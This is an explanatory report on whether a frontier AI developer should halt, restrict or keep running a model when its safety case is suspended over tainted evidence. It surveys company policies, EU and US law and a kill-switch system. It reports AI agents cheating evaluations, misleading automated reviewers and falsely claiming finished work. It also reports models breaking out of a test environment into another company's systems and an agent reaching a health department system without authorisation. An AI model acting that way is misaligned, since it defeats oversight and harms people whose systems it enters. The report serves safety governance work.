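# Operating a frontier AI system while its safety case is suspended

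## What a suspended safety case is and what must be decided

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, aircraft and military equipment, and since about 2024 developers of frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, have begun to adopt the practice. A developer may already be running a model on the basis of a safety case when it learns that some of the evidence came from an untrustworthy source. Until someone redoes the work, the developer cannot tell whether the model is safe or dangerous. In the meantime, it must decide whether customers and its own staff can keep using the model and whether to continue its training programme.

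### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a claim about an outcome follows from a set of smaller claims, the smallest of which are supported by evidence such as test results or expert reports. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components: objectives (the claims about safety that must hold), arguments, evidence, and the scope within which the argument is valid. In the paper's sketch for an imaginary model, the objective is to keep the probability of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten million per year. The scope is a model open to anyone with a free online account, with an AI assistant monitoring for misuse. The evidence includes evaluation reports and a report by outside red-teamers, who attack a system to find its faults. The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers presume the system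 is unsafe until they are given a convincing argument that it is safe.

The reasoning that connects evidence to claims is easy to neglect in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to a published framework that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no reasoning in between. This omission matters more once some of the evidence fails, because the developer then needs the reasoning to see which claims depended on the lost evidence and which can stand without it.

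The British nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Buhl and colleagues write that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led other industries towards it, because following fixed design rules had not pushed companies to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively. Usually, the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a board or a regulator decides. Empirical evidence that the method works is scarce, though most practitioners consider it effective.

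In AI, the practice is newer and looser. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, recommended it on behalf of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced models, as a way to demonstrate safety to decision-makers. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), by 2025 Google DeepMind had committed to safety cases for future models that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to similar documents. These commitments apply to future models, and in September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still called the safety case an "aspirational north star".

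### A case that fails after release

Feakins and colleagues also object more broadly that the AI literature ties safety cases to deployment, when a developer makes a model available to users outside the company. In older industries, the safety case is a working document from first design to decommissioning. One influential AI framework, by Clymer and colleagues, instead concerns a "deployment window", and in much of the literature, a model is considered safe to release because tests at the end of development found nothing bad. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft engineers judge an aeroplane safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing, and that tests such as those for bird strikes are one step among many.

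The complaint is directly relevant to a safety case that fails later. If a developer wrote the case to support a single decision, it will offer little guidance once that decision has been made and the reasons for it no longer hold. And if the case relied almost entirely on tests at the end of development, a developer who stops trusting those tests has little else to rely on.

Some work does look beyond release. The sketch by Buhl, Sett and colleagues allows for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software and a set amount of further training, and requires a new case once the model passes those limits. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a "living safety case", with time-stamped evidence that a reader can trace back to earlier versions of the system. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026)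 critiques Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of covertly pursuing its own aims. It recommends that developers state in advance which events oblige them to reassess a case and the boundaries beyond which the case no longer holds. Its examples of such events include model updates, jumps in capability, changes in the scope of deployment and new intelligence about threats.

Most of these provisions cover changes in the model or its surroundings. When a developer discredits a source of evidence, it loses a reason to believe the model is safe, even though the model itself has not changed.

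A suspended safety case is one that nobody may rely on for now, because some of its support is in doubt and nobody has yet confirmed or refuted it. A reviewer who rejects a case, by contrast, has examined the argument and found that it does not establish its claim, so the developer must change the model or the argument. If nobody ever made a case, no argument counters the presumption that the system is unsafe, and a model that has not yet started work has no users to lose. When a case is suspended, the model is already in use, people depend on it, and part of the argument still stands. Those who would halt the model and those who would keep running it disagree about whether the presumption returns in full at the moment of suspension or only as far as the lost evidence mattered.

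The interim period lasts from the suspension of the safety case until the case is reinstated, replaced or withdrawn. To reinstate it, the developer must re-establish the doubtful support by repeating the work, using other evidence instead, or having someone independent check the work. This process is called revalidation.

### How evidence becomes tainted

Tainted evidence is any evidence that an untrusted source produced, selected or checked. It includes true results, because nobody can tell them from false ones by reading the source's own reports.

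AI systems already do work of this kind. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes an early stage of automation in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. AI agents optimise models against measures of alignment, generate test environments, and monitor other models for misbehaviour, while people set the direction and combine the results into an overall safety assessment. In the plan the paper analyses, each generation of agents also helps supply the safety evidence for the next. A discredited agent could therefore undermine the safety case of a model it never examined, if it had supplied evidence for the safety of the agents that did.

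*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives an idea of how often such agents cheat. Its agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, devised ways to train ten faults, including deception, out of other models, and a separate program scored the results. Chen and colleagues identified 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that copied the benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden step (some attempts fall into more than one category). No cheating attempt became a reported method.

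The rate is low, and the safeguards held. But the rate includes only cases the monitoring caught, and Claude Opus 4.8 again confirmed the flagged cases. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection, and that a researcher more intent on reward could cherry-pick runs or tamper with the scoring.

There is less evidence of deliberate sabotage than of lesser dishonesty. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tested models as research assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed instance of sabotage. But according to developers' own figures, cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of cases when given impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples.

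Bowkis and colleagues argue that evidence can mislead badly even when no agent intends it to. Developers train agents on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be those that human reviewers miss. Some will be errors that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. If an agent designs a flawed measure of alignment, all later work that optimises against it inherits the flaw. Work by similar agents also tends to contain the same errors, so ten papers that each find a model safe are much weaker evidence than their number suggests if they all rest on one mistaken assumption.

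A careful reader can often allow for ordinary problems with a test, such as a small sample, noisy scoring or an unrealistic setting, by running more trials or leaving a wider margin. Taint is harder to allow for because the source may have chosen what to hide, in which case the missing results are likely to be the ones that mattered most. More data from the same source helps little, since even a thousand clean runs prove almost nothing if the source chose which runs to report. Unlike noise, a falsified result in one test is also a reason to distrust everything else from the same source.

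Concealment is easiest where people see only the finished product. In their debate sketch, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues imagine an agent that works in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours, does work that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. They set out to rule out the agent sabotaging the research, for example by producing false results.

How far taint spreads depends on what its source could access. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, each agent had to describe its method before it saw any result. The system then froze the description, and the operating system blocked the agent from accessing the final test data. A developer with such records can still use some of a discredited agent's work, because the agent could not have altered the scores. Without such records, the developer has to treat everything the agent handled as tainted.

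### An invented example

Suppose a company offers a model to customers, has its own staff use it every day, and is still training it. The model's safety case rests on three supports.

- **Human red-teaming.** A team of people attacked the version that now serves customers and found nothing serious. They planned the work and wrote it up themselves.
- **An alignment audit.** An AI researcher, which is a separate AI system, put the model through hundreds of situations meant to bring out deception or sabotage, and reported almost none.
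- **A monitor.** The company's engineers built a program that reads the model's outputs and alerts staff to suspicious ones. The AI researcher wrote the tests that showed how reliably it does so.

Staff then discover that the AI researcher falsified results in another project. They do not know whether it also falsified results in the audit or rigged the tests of the monitor, and the company suspends the safety case.

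The audit is entirely tainted. The monitor still runs and may be excellent, but nobody now knows how much it misses. The red-teaming is surviving evidence, meaning that it does not depend on the discredited source. It would lose that status if the AI researcher turned out to have chosen the attacks or summarised the transcripts. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues suggest that several flawed arguments may together make a decent safety case, provided that they are independent, but two of the three supports in this case came from the same source.

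### Three answers for three activities

The company has to make a separate choice for each of three activities: deployment, training (computation that changes the model's parameters) and internal use, in which the company's own staff and automated systems work with the model. It can halt the activity until revalidation is complete. It can continue under fallback safeguards, which are restrictions or protections added temporarily to stand in for the assurance it has lost. Or it can continue on the surviving evidence, if it judges that evidence to be enough. In the example, the choices might look like this.

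| | Deployment | Training | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | The company withdraws the model from customers. | The company stops the run and keeps the last saved version. | Staff and automated systems stop using the model, for safety research too. |
| **Fallback safeguards** | Customers keep a version without its riskier functions, and people review a sample of its outputs. | The run continues with no internet access, and staff inspect saved versions at short intervals. | Named staff use the model for listed tasks, and a person approves each consequential action. |
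| **Surviving evidence** | Service continues unchanged on the strength of the red-teaming. | The run continues as planned, if the red-teaming still applies to the changed model. | Use continues wherever the red-teaming covers it. |

The company need not give the same answer for all three activities, since they rely on different protections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes relying more on sandboxing (confining a model to a closed computing environment) and monitoring during training, when the model's alignment is less certain, and increasingly on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains broader access. Under that pattern, losing the audit would weaken the case for deployment and internal use more than the case for training, while doubt about the monitor would directly weaken the case for training.

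The surviving evidence also applies to some activities more than others. The red team tested the version that customers now use, so its findings apply most directly to deployment. They apply less to internal use if staff give the model access to code and tools that customers cannot reach, and they become less applicable to training with each update to the parameters. A company might therefore keep a restricted service open to customers while it halts the training run.

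The choices also affect one another. If staff were relying on the model to help repeat the audit, halting internal use would slow the revalidation. If the training run continues, it will produce a different model from the one the company is trying to revalidate, and the new model will need its own safety case.

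## What developers' frameworks and the law say about a safety case that lapses

The company in the example would have some guidance to draw on. Frontier developers publish policies on when they will hold a model back, and the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that bear on the question. Most of these policies and laws cover cases where a developer finds that a model is more dangerous than its current safeguards can handle. Few directly address a suspended safety case, where the developer has lost evidence that the system is safe but the safeguards may still be adequate.

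The emphasis on safeguards goes back to the first such policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared three of them in an early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's mitigations were insufficient to manage the risks. A company that has just discarded its alignment audit does not know whether its mitigations are sufficient, so it cannot easily tell whether it has met such a condition.

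### Halting when safeguards are missing

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks, has the clearest halting rule. It sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. If a model reaches the highest level, Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it specifies safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. An internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

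A capability triggers the rule, so the rule does not directly apply to the invented example. The tainted audit tested for deception and sabotage, and losing it does not make the model better at hacking. This would change if the AI researcher had also run the tests that placed the model below the Critical level, because the company would then have no good grounds for assigning the model to any level.

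According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion policy on how the company meets its legal obligations, OpenAI has sometimes treated models as past a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it. If OpenAI did the same when capability tests were compromised, the loss of evidence would trigger the rule for missing safeguards, and development would halt. But the framework cites this practice only as an example of past caution, and OpenAI could decide differently next time.

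People have disagreed about whether OpenAI followed the Critical rule even where it plainly applies. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Experts quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) thought the models might have entered the category for which OpenAI's own policy required a temporary pause. The following month, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Most of the text dates from December 2023, and OpenAI says it no longer fits the systems the company is building (The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Many of the dangers it covers were theoretical when OpenAI first wrote it (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

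Anthropic once had a comparable rule but has since loosened it. In version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, Anthropic committed to withdrawing a model from customers if the model needed stronger safeguards than the company could provide and interim measures could not make up the difference. In that case, it would also not train models of similar or greater capability. The policy also required a form of safety case. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes the requirement for an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels.

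Version 3 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause. It relies instead on published roadmaps for safety work and on risk reports. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer stop development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under version 2, a reviewer could have argued that Anthropic should pause because safeguards nobody can vouch for do not meet the required standard. Under version 3, the same reviewer would also have to consider how far ahead Anthropic is, and no safety case contains evidence about that.

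Anthropic says its commitment to scaling safely has not changed. According to Axios, the company argued in August 2026 that its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. A developer can make that argument only while it trusts its evidence about the guardrails, so a developer that had just suspended its safety case could not use it.

More recent proposals still concentrate on safeguards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes OpenAI's plan for industry-wide rules. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards at each capability threshold before going further. The plan does not specify where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass it.

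### When the justification itself is in doubt

The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published on 28 May 2026, comes closer to addressing lost evidence. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, for some risks, models it uses internally. Before accepting the risk that remains after its safeguards, OpenAI writes a justification that includes the foreseeable conditions under which it "may no longer hold". For models subject to EU law, OpenAI also commits to updating its model report, the document that records the risk assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined".

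A falsified audit would fit that wording, but it does not resemble any of OpenAI's three examples: a material change in capability through further training, a riskier use or integration of the model, and a serious incident.

The scheduled reviews have the same gap. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one. A scheduled review could therefore miss a case where the evidence has failed but the capabilities are the same. OpenAI would then have to rely on its separate duty to act when the basis for its decision is undermined, and someone would have to notice the problem before OpenAI could act on it.

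The framework also has no rule on whether the model keeps running while OpenAI completes a new risk assessment. OpenAI updates the model report after that assessment. It does not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it may approve continued development and internal use if the risk is acceptable, but a suspended safety case supports neither finding. OpenAI could treat the discovery as a safety incident. Its response teams would then investigate and, if necessary, contain the incident. They would have the authority to restrict the model, but no obligation to do so.

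Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves a similar gap, with no stated rule for the time between finding a fault in a safety case and finishing the revision. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" can go on general release only after a corporate governance body has judged its safety case adequate. For the levels that concern AI research, this review also covers large-scale internal deployment. After release, DeepMind may revise both the case and the safeguards as it learns from red-teaming and updates its view of the threats.

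In November 2026 OpenAI described three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), and it requires a safety review before a model advances from one to the next. If the evidence behind an earlier review no longer holds, the company must still decide whether the model has to go back a stage. OpenAI has already made a related decision. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, criticises the company for restoring internal access to a model in July 2026 against a standard it had never really formalised.

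### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, address the question much more directly. They cover reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI believes developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run, so a run already under way needs a justification as much as a new one.

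The guidelines also cover the loss of that justification. Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that staff should immediately activate a plan to pause all affected runs once they discover a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security vulnerability. This threshold is low, because the pause comes before anyone has established whether the problem does invalidate the case. OpenAI may not have had falsified evidence in mind, but on a natural reading, the company in the invented example would have to pause its RL run as soon as it learned that the AI researcher had made up results elsewhere.

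Before a run goes ahead, a member of another team writes a dissent report on the safety case, looking for flaws in the argument and giving an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run alone. Bu adds that auditors should have enough access to verify what the case contains, and that the leader responsible for the run answers for the safety case in performance reviews.

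These checks would help against some kinds of taint. For example, a dissenter who asked where the audit came from might notice that one AI system supplied two of the three supports. But they would probably miss falsified data if they read only the finished document, because the argument built on that data could still be sound.

Other parts of the guidelines make it easier to assess the damage afterwards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that developers keep records of what their agents do in a form that nobody can alter, such as write-once storage. Investigators could then compare what a discredited agent did with what it reported. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's output, such as in training data or in grading another model's work,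 so that they can remove the output's effects if necessary.

Pausing training only stops the parameters from changing further. If the discredited AI researcher had been grading the model's answers during training, its judgements would already have shaped the parameters, and the company would need to go back to a version saved before the grading began. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz records in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the guidelines include the ability to roll back a run. A developer that can trace the grader's work knows how far back to go.

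OpenAI suggests using AI agents, alongside human reviewers, to find and repair faulty training environments. This could make the original problem worse, because if the agents turn out to be untrustworthy, the evidence that the environments are sound can't be fully trusted either.

The guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express points out. A company that followed them could pause its RL run while customers and staff kept using a model whose safety case had failed for the same reason. OpenAI presents them as early guidance that it is still putting into practice and expects to revise. Mowshowitz thinks the full list is a good target, but doubts that meeting all of it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He particularly worries about OpenAI's reliance on listing the remaining risks, presumably because the list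 will be incomplete.

OpenAI already applies a firmer rule to doubts about a model's behaviour. After the Hugging Face incident, it extended its monitoring of models that use tools. Automated investigators examine suspicious activity, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of discovering a concern. If the alert is for a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The rule applies to RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and to all tool use by the more capable Astra models.

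OpenAI has decided that an alert nobody can explain stops the work, even though it may turn out to be harmless. The pause plan in the September guidelines takes the same approach to safety cases, but it has no published deadline for deciding whether a problem is serious enough for a pause.

### Control Room

In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can enforce such a pause by cutting research jobs off from the models they use. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) gives the fullest account of how it works.

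1. A researcher starts a job, such as an RL experiment or an evaluation. The job's code registers with Control Room under an approved safety case and receives an identifier.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends a request with its identifier to an inference engine, the system that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission to run. If it does, the engine generates the output.
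4. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the job's identifier as stopped.
5. The engine checks the job's next request, finds that it no longer has permission, and refuses it.

The refusals begin at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives the order. The system briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests, which causes the delay, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, the engines refuse every request until it works again, The Indian Express reports.

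OpenAI put the control in the inference engines because researchers constantly change their jobs' code. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that this makes the jobs a poor place for critical protections, whereas all requests for output pass through a few uniform routes. A stopped job's code may keep running, but it gets no more output from the model, so a stopped RL run can no longer produce the attempts the model would learn from.

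According to Raj, OpenAI requires every research job that involves agentic inference, in which a model carries out tasks in several steps, to be linked to an approved safety case. This is a notable advance on its position in September, when it described safety cases as something to work towards. It is unclear how rigorous a case must be to be approved.

Control Room records which jobs are registered under each safety case, so in principle it should be able to stop all of them almost at once when the case is suspended. But ETV Bharat, Raj, The Indian Express and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* all describe a stop that begins with an instruction about a job. None mentions a step in which suspending a safety case withdraws permission from its jobs.

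OpenAI's September guidelines call for pausing the affected RL runs, which Control Room can do in seconds, but a person has to order it. Evaluations, data processing and other research jobs are linked to a safety case, but OpenAI has published no rule on what should happen when that case lapses. A job whose safety case lapses keeps running until someone intervenes, whereas all jobs lose access to their models by default if Control Room goes down.

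The 35 seconds also cover only the last and easiest part of the process. As CIOL notes, someone or something must first detect the problem and decide to act. In the invented example, staff might take weeks to establish which jobs relied on the AI researcher's work. OpenAI has not published figures on how often it has used Control Room, or independent tests of how well it performs. Control Room also covers only research. A decision to stop deployment would go through the systems that serve customers, which have their own means of taking a model down.

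### What the law requires

European law goes furthest. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole European market. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets out one way to comply. Signatories agree to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or likely to become so soon, signatories must act before proceeding, which may mean restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, adding safeguards, and assessing the risks again.

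This rule covers all three activities in the example and depends on a positive finding. A strict reader could conclude that a finding based on falsified evidence was never valid, so the developer must stop until it makes a new one. A more lenient reader would let the old finding stand until a new assessment replaced it. The Code contains no express rule on which reading is correct.

The Code says more than OpenAI's framework about what counts as losing a justification. Like OpenAI, the signatories must update the model report when they have reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined their reasons for accepting the risk. The Code's examples include developments that cast doubt on the validity of the evaluations, or suggest for other reasons that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate. An audit by a discredited AI researcher would clearly fit that description. The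 developer would have to redo the affected assessment and send the update within a reasonable time to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Meanwhile, the model could stay in service unless the developer or the Commission concluded that the rule on acceptable risk required otherwise.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Where necessary and appropriate, it may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments to reduce the risk, which the Commission can then make binding. It could therefore impose fallback safeguards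 instead of a halt. These powers are mainly useful against deployment, because withdrawing a model from the European market would not by itself end a training run in California or stop staff there from using the model.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) gives the state no equivalent power. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's is the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The law makes a developer's own rules enforceable but does not supply rules the developer left out. California could act if OpenAI ignored its stated limits on deployment, but it would have much less to enforce if OpenAI kept a model running during a reassessment, which the framework does not forbid.

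SB 53 could still affect a company with a suspended safety case in other ways. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that kept citing the tainted audit in public after discovering the fraud would risk breaking the law. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. If an AI system working as a researcher falsified results to get round its developer's monitoring, that might count as such an incident, but only if the deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Under both reporting duties, the company would still decide whether to run the model.

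New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, adds little on this point. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and an official could have argued that running a model without a valid safety case created such a risk. The final version drops the ban and largely follows California's approach, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

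### The rules by activity

The table separates the rules that apply when safeguards are missing from those that apply when a developer has lost the evidence for them.

| Activity | When safeguards are missing | When evidence is lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Deployment** | OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. DeepMind requires an adequate safety case before general release at a critical capability level. Signatories of the EU Code restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary, and the Commission can request the same. | Signatories of the EU Code reassess the risk and update the model report. Whether service must stop in the meantime depends on how strictly one reads the Code's rule on acceptable risk. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no duty to stop. |
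| **Training** | OpenAI halts development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in version 3 of its policy. Signatories of the EU Code continue development only if the risk is acceptable. | OpenAI's guidelines call for a pause of all affected RL runs when a new problem could invalidate the safety case. They do not cover other kinds of training. |
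| **Internal use** | OpenAI may approve internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. DeepMind reviews safety cases for some large-scale internal deployments. The EU Code applies the same condition to use as to development. | OpenAI requires an approved safety case for agentic research jobs and can stop a job within 35 seconds of an order. It has published no rule that a lapsed case triggers the order. |

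## The case for halting until the safety case is re-established

The gap in these frameworks would close if a lapsed safety case halted everything that depended on it until revalidation was complete. Aviation regulators have grounded aircraft several times on similar reasoning, and in September 2026 a US state asked a court to apply a version of it to OpenAI.

### Why a lapsed case might mean a halt

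Suppose the reviewers in the invented example would have refused to launch the model on the red-teaming alone. The red-teaming is now the only support the company can rely on, and an advocate of halting would say it is also too little to justify keeping the model running. The model was launched only because someone gave the company unreliable results, which is a poor reason to let the company continue operating it.

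The burden of proof also favours halting. Buhl and colleagues place it on the developer, and the discovery of fraud is no reason to shift it. Once a service is running, however, people tend to ask those who would stop it to show that it is doing harm. Outsiders can rarely do so, because the developer has the model, the logs and the staff who understand them.

Advocates also argue that a company that halts a safe model loses revenue and time, while a dangerous model left running might help someone commit a mass killing or copy itself beyond the company's reach, and no later correction would undo that. Mowshowitz accepts some expected damage from training if it stays well within OpenAI's ability to pay and OpenAI does pay, but he thinks unbounded damage is potentially very different. A company that has just lost its evidence about deception and sabotage can't easily tell which kind of damage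 it is risking.

Halting also gives the company a stronger motive to finish revalidation, because it loses money every day until the work is done. Revalidation is slow and expensive, and a company that keeps operating gains little from it except permission to do what it is already doing.

Sean Heelan, whose comment Mowshowitz reproduces, applies this reasoning to training. In his view, OpenAI starts from the position that its reinforcement learning must happen and that it will try to minimise incidents. He argues that a developer should train only after guaranteeing that its runs will not interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, and that any difficulty in giving this guarantee is the developer's problem.

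### Florida's request for a court-ordered halt

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has gone furthest in trying to impose a halt. On 28 September 2026 he asked a state court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing any new model without independent third-party guardrails and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The motion builds on his June lawsuit, in which he accuses the company of deceptive trade practices, negligence, failure to warn and creating a public nuisance. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development* reports that he cites incidents including the Hugging Face breach and an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department system.

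Uthmeier puts the burden of proof on OpenAI, which he says admits to providing a service "without fully knowing how it works". He also argues that the company has conceded irreversible harm, since its leaders describe the technology as a threat to human survival. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes him calling this a rare injunction that the defendants themselves have publicly endorsed, a reference to chief executive Sam Altman's calls for the industry to slow down.

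The motion would halt training but leave most of deployment running. Adults in Florida could still use ChatGPT, though OpenAI would have to stop offering it to minors there and stop misrepresenting how safe it is. Uthmeier alleges that adequate assurance never existed, not that anyone falsified OpenAI's safety evidence, so the situation he describes is closer to a missing safety case than a suspended one. But outside approval before work resumes is also a form of revalidation, and a developer could adopt it without a court order.

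In court, the burden of proof also falls on Uthmeier, who must persuade a judge that OpenAI's development is dangerous, whereas a safety reviewer would expect OpenAI to show that it is safe. Someone seeking a temporary injunction normally has to show that they are likely to win the lawsuit and that waiting would cause harm no later award could repair. Mowshowitz does not know whether the suit has merit and reports that some commentators doubt that it does, on free-speech grounds.

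OpenAI answered that it had already paused training of its most capable models and wanted policies for the whole industry rather than one company. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported that a federal judge had returned the underlying lawsuit to the state courts earlier in September. In late October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* still described the injunction as a request and mentioned no ruling.

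### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented argument for halting is the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, which regulators allowed to keep flying after a fatal crash. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft's MCAS software was designed to push the nose down when the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. A faulty sensor gave a falsely steep reading, and MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counteract it.

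Boeing had treated the pilots as the backup for such a failure, assuming they would respond correctly within four seconds. But the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the airlines or the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

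In November 2018, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. The published text, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), states that an unsafe condition exists and is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. Airlines had three days to add a procedure to the flight manual for crews to follow if the aircraft kept forcing its nose down. The FAA put the cost at one hour's work, or $85 per aircraft, and called the directive "interim action".

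The FAA already knew a good deal about the cause when it issued the directive. Its administrator later told Congress in writing that the agency had by then decided that the permanent remedy was a design change to MCAS. An earlier draft of the directive mentioned MCAS, but the FAA removed the reference because it feared that an unfamiliar name would confuse crews in an emergency. The interim measure therefore depended on the same assumption about pilots that Boeing had used to justify the design, and it followed an analysis by Boeing.

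In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that leaving MCAS as it was would lead to more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the fleet's 30-year life, even with the new procedure. The Associated Press reported the estimate a year later (Koenig, 2019, *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix*). The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft fly in the meantime.

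Seven more months of flying might have looked tolerable because, by a rough calculation, the chance of a crash in that time was a little over 2%. The staff assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft. If all of them flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years. The 387 aircraft in the fleet by March 2019 would fly about 225 aircraft-years in seven months. The chance of a crash would be somewhat higher if the fleet took years to reach full size.

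But the estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly, and Boeing's simulator test gave reason to doubt that. If half of all crews failed, the same calculation would predict more than one crash before July. A developer with a suspended safety case could easily make the same mistake. In the invented example, the company might calculate that a few more weeks of service carry little risk because its monitor catches nearly all bad behaviour, using a catch rate from tests that the discredited AI researcher wrote.

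In December 2018, Boeing told the FAA that its safety analysis of the 737 MAX had identified false readings from a single sensor but not analysed them, and that nobody had redone the analysis after a design change to MCAS. Boeing concluded that it had broken no rules, and an FAA draft review in February 2019 also found no breach. Both reviews covered whether Boeing had followed the certification process, so they left open whether the aircraft was safe. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAXs between the two crashes.

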